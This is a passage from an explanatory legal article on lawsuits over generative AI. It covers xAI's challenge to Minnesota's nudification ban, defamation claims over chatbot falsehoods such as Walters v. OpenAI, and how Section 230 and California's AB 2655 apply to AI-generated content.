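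#### Rulings about delay and harm

No court has yet decided whether the law is constitutional. Judge Donovan Frank (2026), in *Order*, refused on July 31 to block the law before it took effect, because xAI had waited nearly three months after it was signed to ask him to do so. He cited the ruling against Mary Franson, a state legislator who had waited much longer to challenge Minnesota's election deepfake law.

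On September 4, Frank also denied a preliminary injunction. He wrote that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have acted sooner, and that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state, as quoted in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). He also considered changes xAI had made to Grok after the law took effect, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. Frank called the constitutional issues "complex" and said he would address them when ruling on the state's motion to dismiss.

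The Eighth Circuit blocked the law on October 2 while it considers xAI's appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons. Judges normally consider the likelihood of success before they grant such an order, so it is some evidence that xAI may win. But the judges may have disagreed with Frank only about the delay.

Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, suggests that the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have to be liable. But Frank ruled only on harm, delay and the public interest, and the Eighth Circuit could limit its decision to those issues, as it did in Franson's case.

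### False statements about real people

Minnesota's law seeks to impose liability without fault, but American defamation law must require fault, even when a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime and nobody at the company has read the accusation.

The leading case began in 2023, when Fred Riehl, the editor of a gun-news website, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. ChatGPT's answer named Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, as a defendant accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon found that the claim was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI anyway.

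In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* on three separate grounds:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI warned users about errors, and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it.
- **Fault.** OpenAI had worked to reduce errors, and Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. He also could not show actual malice, because nobody at OpenAI knew about the answer.
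- **Damages.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

The second ground matters most for later cases. Walters argued in effect that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would sometimes make things up. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability. She was right that an error alone does not prove carelessness, but a plaintiff with expert evidence that the company skipped an inexpensive safeguard would have a much better claim. The first ground also applies less broadly than it seems to, because a warning at the bottom of the screen should not excuse every false accusation, particularly if the company advertises its product as a reliable source of information.

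Two other plaintiffs have facts that Walters lacked. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, said he told Meta in August 2024 that its chatbot was falsely linking him to the January 6 riot at the U.S. Capitol, and that it kept doing so for months. Meta settled his suit in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI. In October 2025 he sued Google for $15 million over false claims about him, including accusations of sexual assault. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had misused developer tools to induce the errors and had not identified anyone they misled.

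Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has stronger evidence of harm. It says Google's AI-written search summaries falsely stated that the state attorney general was suing it over its sales practices, and that customers canceled contracts as a result. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. Wolf River seeks more than $100 million. If the court treats it as a private figure, it can recover its proven losses by showing that Google was negligent.

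The table compares the two standards as a chatbot's maker learns more.

| What the company knows | Negligence (private person) | Actual malice (public figure) |
|---|---|---|
| Its model sometimes invents facts | Depends on its testing, safeguards and warnings | Not met |
| Its model has made a specific false accusation, and the subject has sent proof | Probably met if it does nothing and the model repeats the claim | Possibly met, if responsible employees realized the claim was probably false |
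| The model has invented a new accusation about someone who complained before | Easier to prove than the first time | Doubtful, because nobody knew about the new claim |
| Its employees instructed the model to make the accusation and knew it was false | Met | Met |

Eugene Volokh's proposal in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) is based on the second row. He argues that a company should be liable if it learns of a specific libel and fails to take reasonable steps to block it. To decide whether a company was negligent, he would look at the system's design, such as whether it checks that a quotation it attributes to a newspaper exists.

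Liability after notice would fit Starbuck's complaint against Meta, but it would bring back the problem in *Smith*. A politician could send a company a notice denying a true report of corruption, and the company would find it cheaper to block all questions about the politician than to investigate. Requiring some proof with each notice would reduce the incentive to block but not eliminate it.

### Section 230

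Federal law largely shields platforms from liability for content that users post, regardless of what the platforms know about it. Section 230, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider," as quoted in Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

Section 230 protects platforms more than the First Amendment requires. In 1995 an anonymous AOL user posted fake advertisements for T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number in them. Angry strangers flooded him with calls. He told AOL about the posts, but more appeared. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his suit even though AOL knew about the posts. The judges feared that if a complaint were enough to create liability,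 services would delete whatever anyone complained about.

Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, but it does not block federal criminal law and has a few other exceptions, including one for intellectual property. This is why Congress could order platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours, while a state that tries something similar for political deepfakes faces a conflict with Section 230 before a court considers the First Amendment.

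#### California's AB 2655

In 2024, California passed AB 2655, which required platforms with at least a million users in the state to remove certain deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report and to label other election fakes. A platform had to remove content only if it knew that the content met the law's definition or recklessly disregarded whether it did. Candidates and officials could ask a court to enforce the law.

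X Corp. and the video platform Rumble challenged AB 2655 along with Christopher Kohls and The Babylon Bee. In August 2025 Judge Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode the entire law. The law's knowledge requirement made no difference, because Section 230 protects a platform's decision to leave up a user's post even if the platform knows the post is false. California had argued that the law allowed only court orders, not damages, but Section 230 forbids any inconsistent state "cause of action," which is broad enough to include a suit for an order.

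The labeling duty was a slightly harder question, since a label is the platform's own statement. But a platform would have had to examine users' posts and label those that met the state's definition, so the duty still arose from what other people had published.

California's appeal is before the Ninth Circuit, where the challengers filed their answering briefs in 2026. Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment, and the appeals judges need not decide it if they agree with him about Section 230. If they disagree, the state will still face the free-speech objections that defeated AB 2839 and the argument that a 72-hour deadline encourages platforms to remove lawful satire.

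#### Content from the company's own model

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided. Its definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The site had required people looking for housing to answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation, then used the answers to match them.

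A chatbot that generates a false embezzlement charge seems plainly to fail that test, because the false charge is the unlawful part and the model created it. At a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting or arranging other people's material. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 against Walters.

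The defense is more plausible when a model repeats what someone else wrote. If a search summary accurately quotes a false newspaper article, Google can say that the newspaper provided the information. If the summary combines two true articles into a false accusation, as Wolf River's complaint suggests, no other website has made that accusation. Users can also supply the unlawful content themselves. Someone who types a libel and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling has provided nearly all of it, whereas someone who asks an innocent question has provided none.

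A nudified image comes partly from the user, who supplies the photograph and asks for the abuse, and partly from the model, which generates the naked body. Minnesota's statute leaves Section 230 intact, so a court may have to decide who created the picture. Minnesota argued that xAI has no speech interest because Grok's users create the images, but if users create them, xAI has a better claim to Section 230 protection. xAI could weaken that claim by arguing that the images are its own expression.
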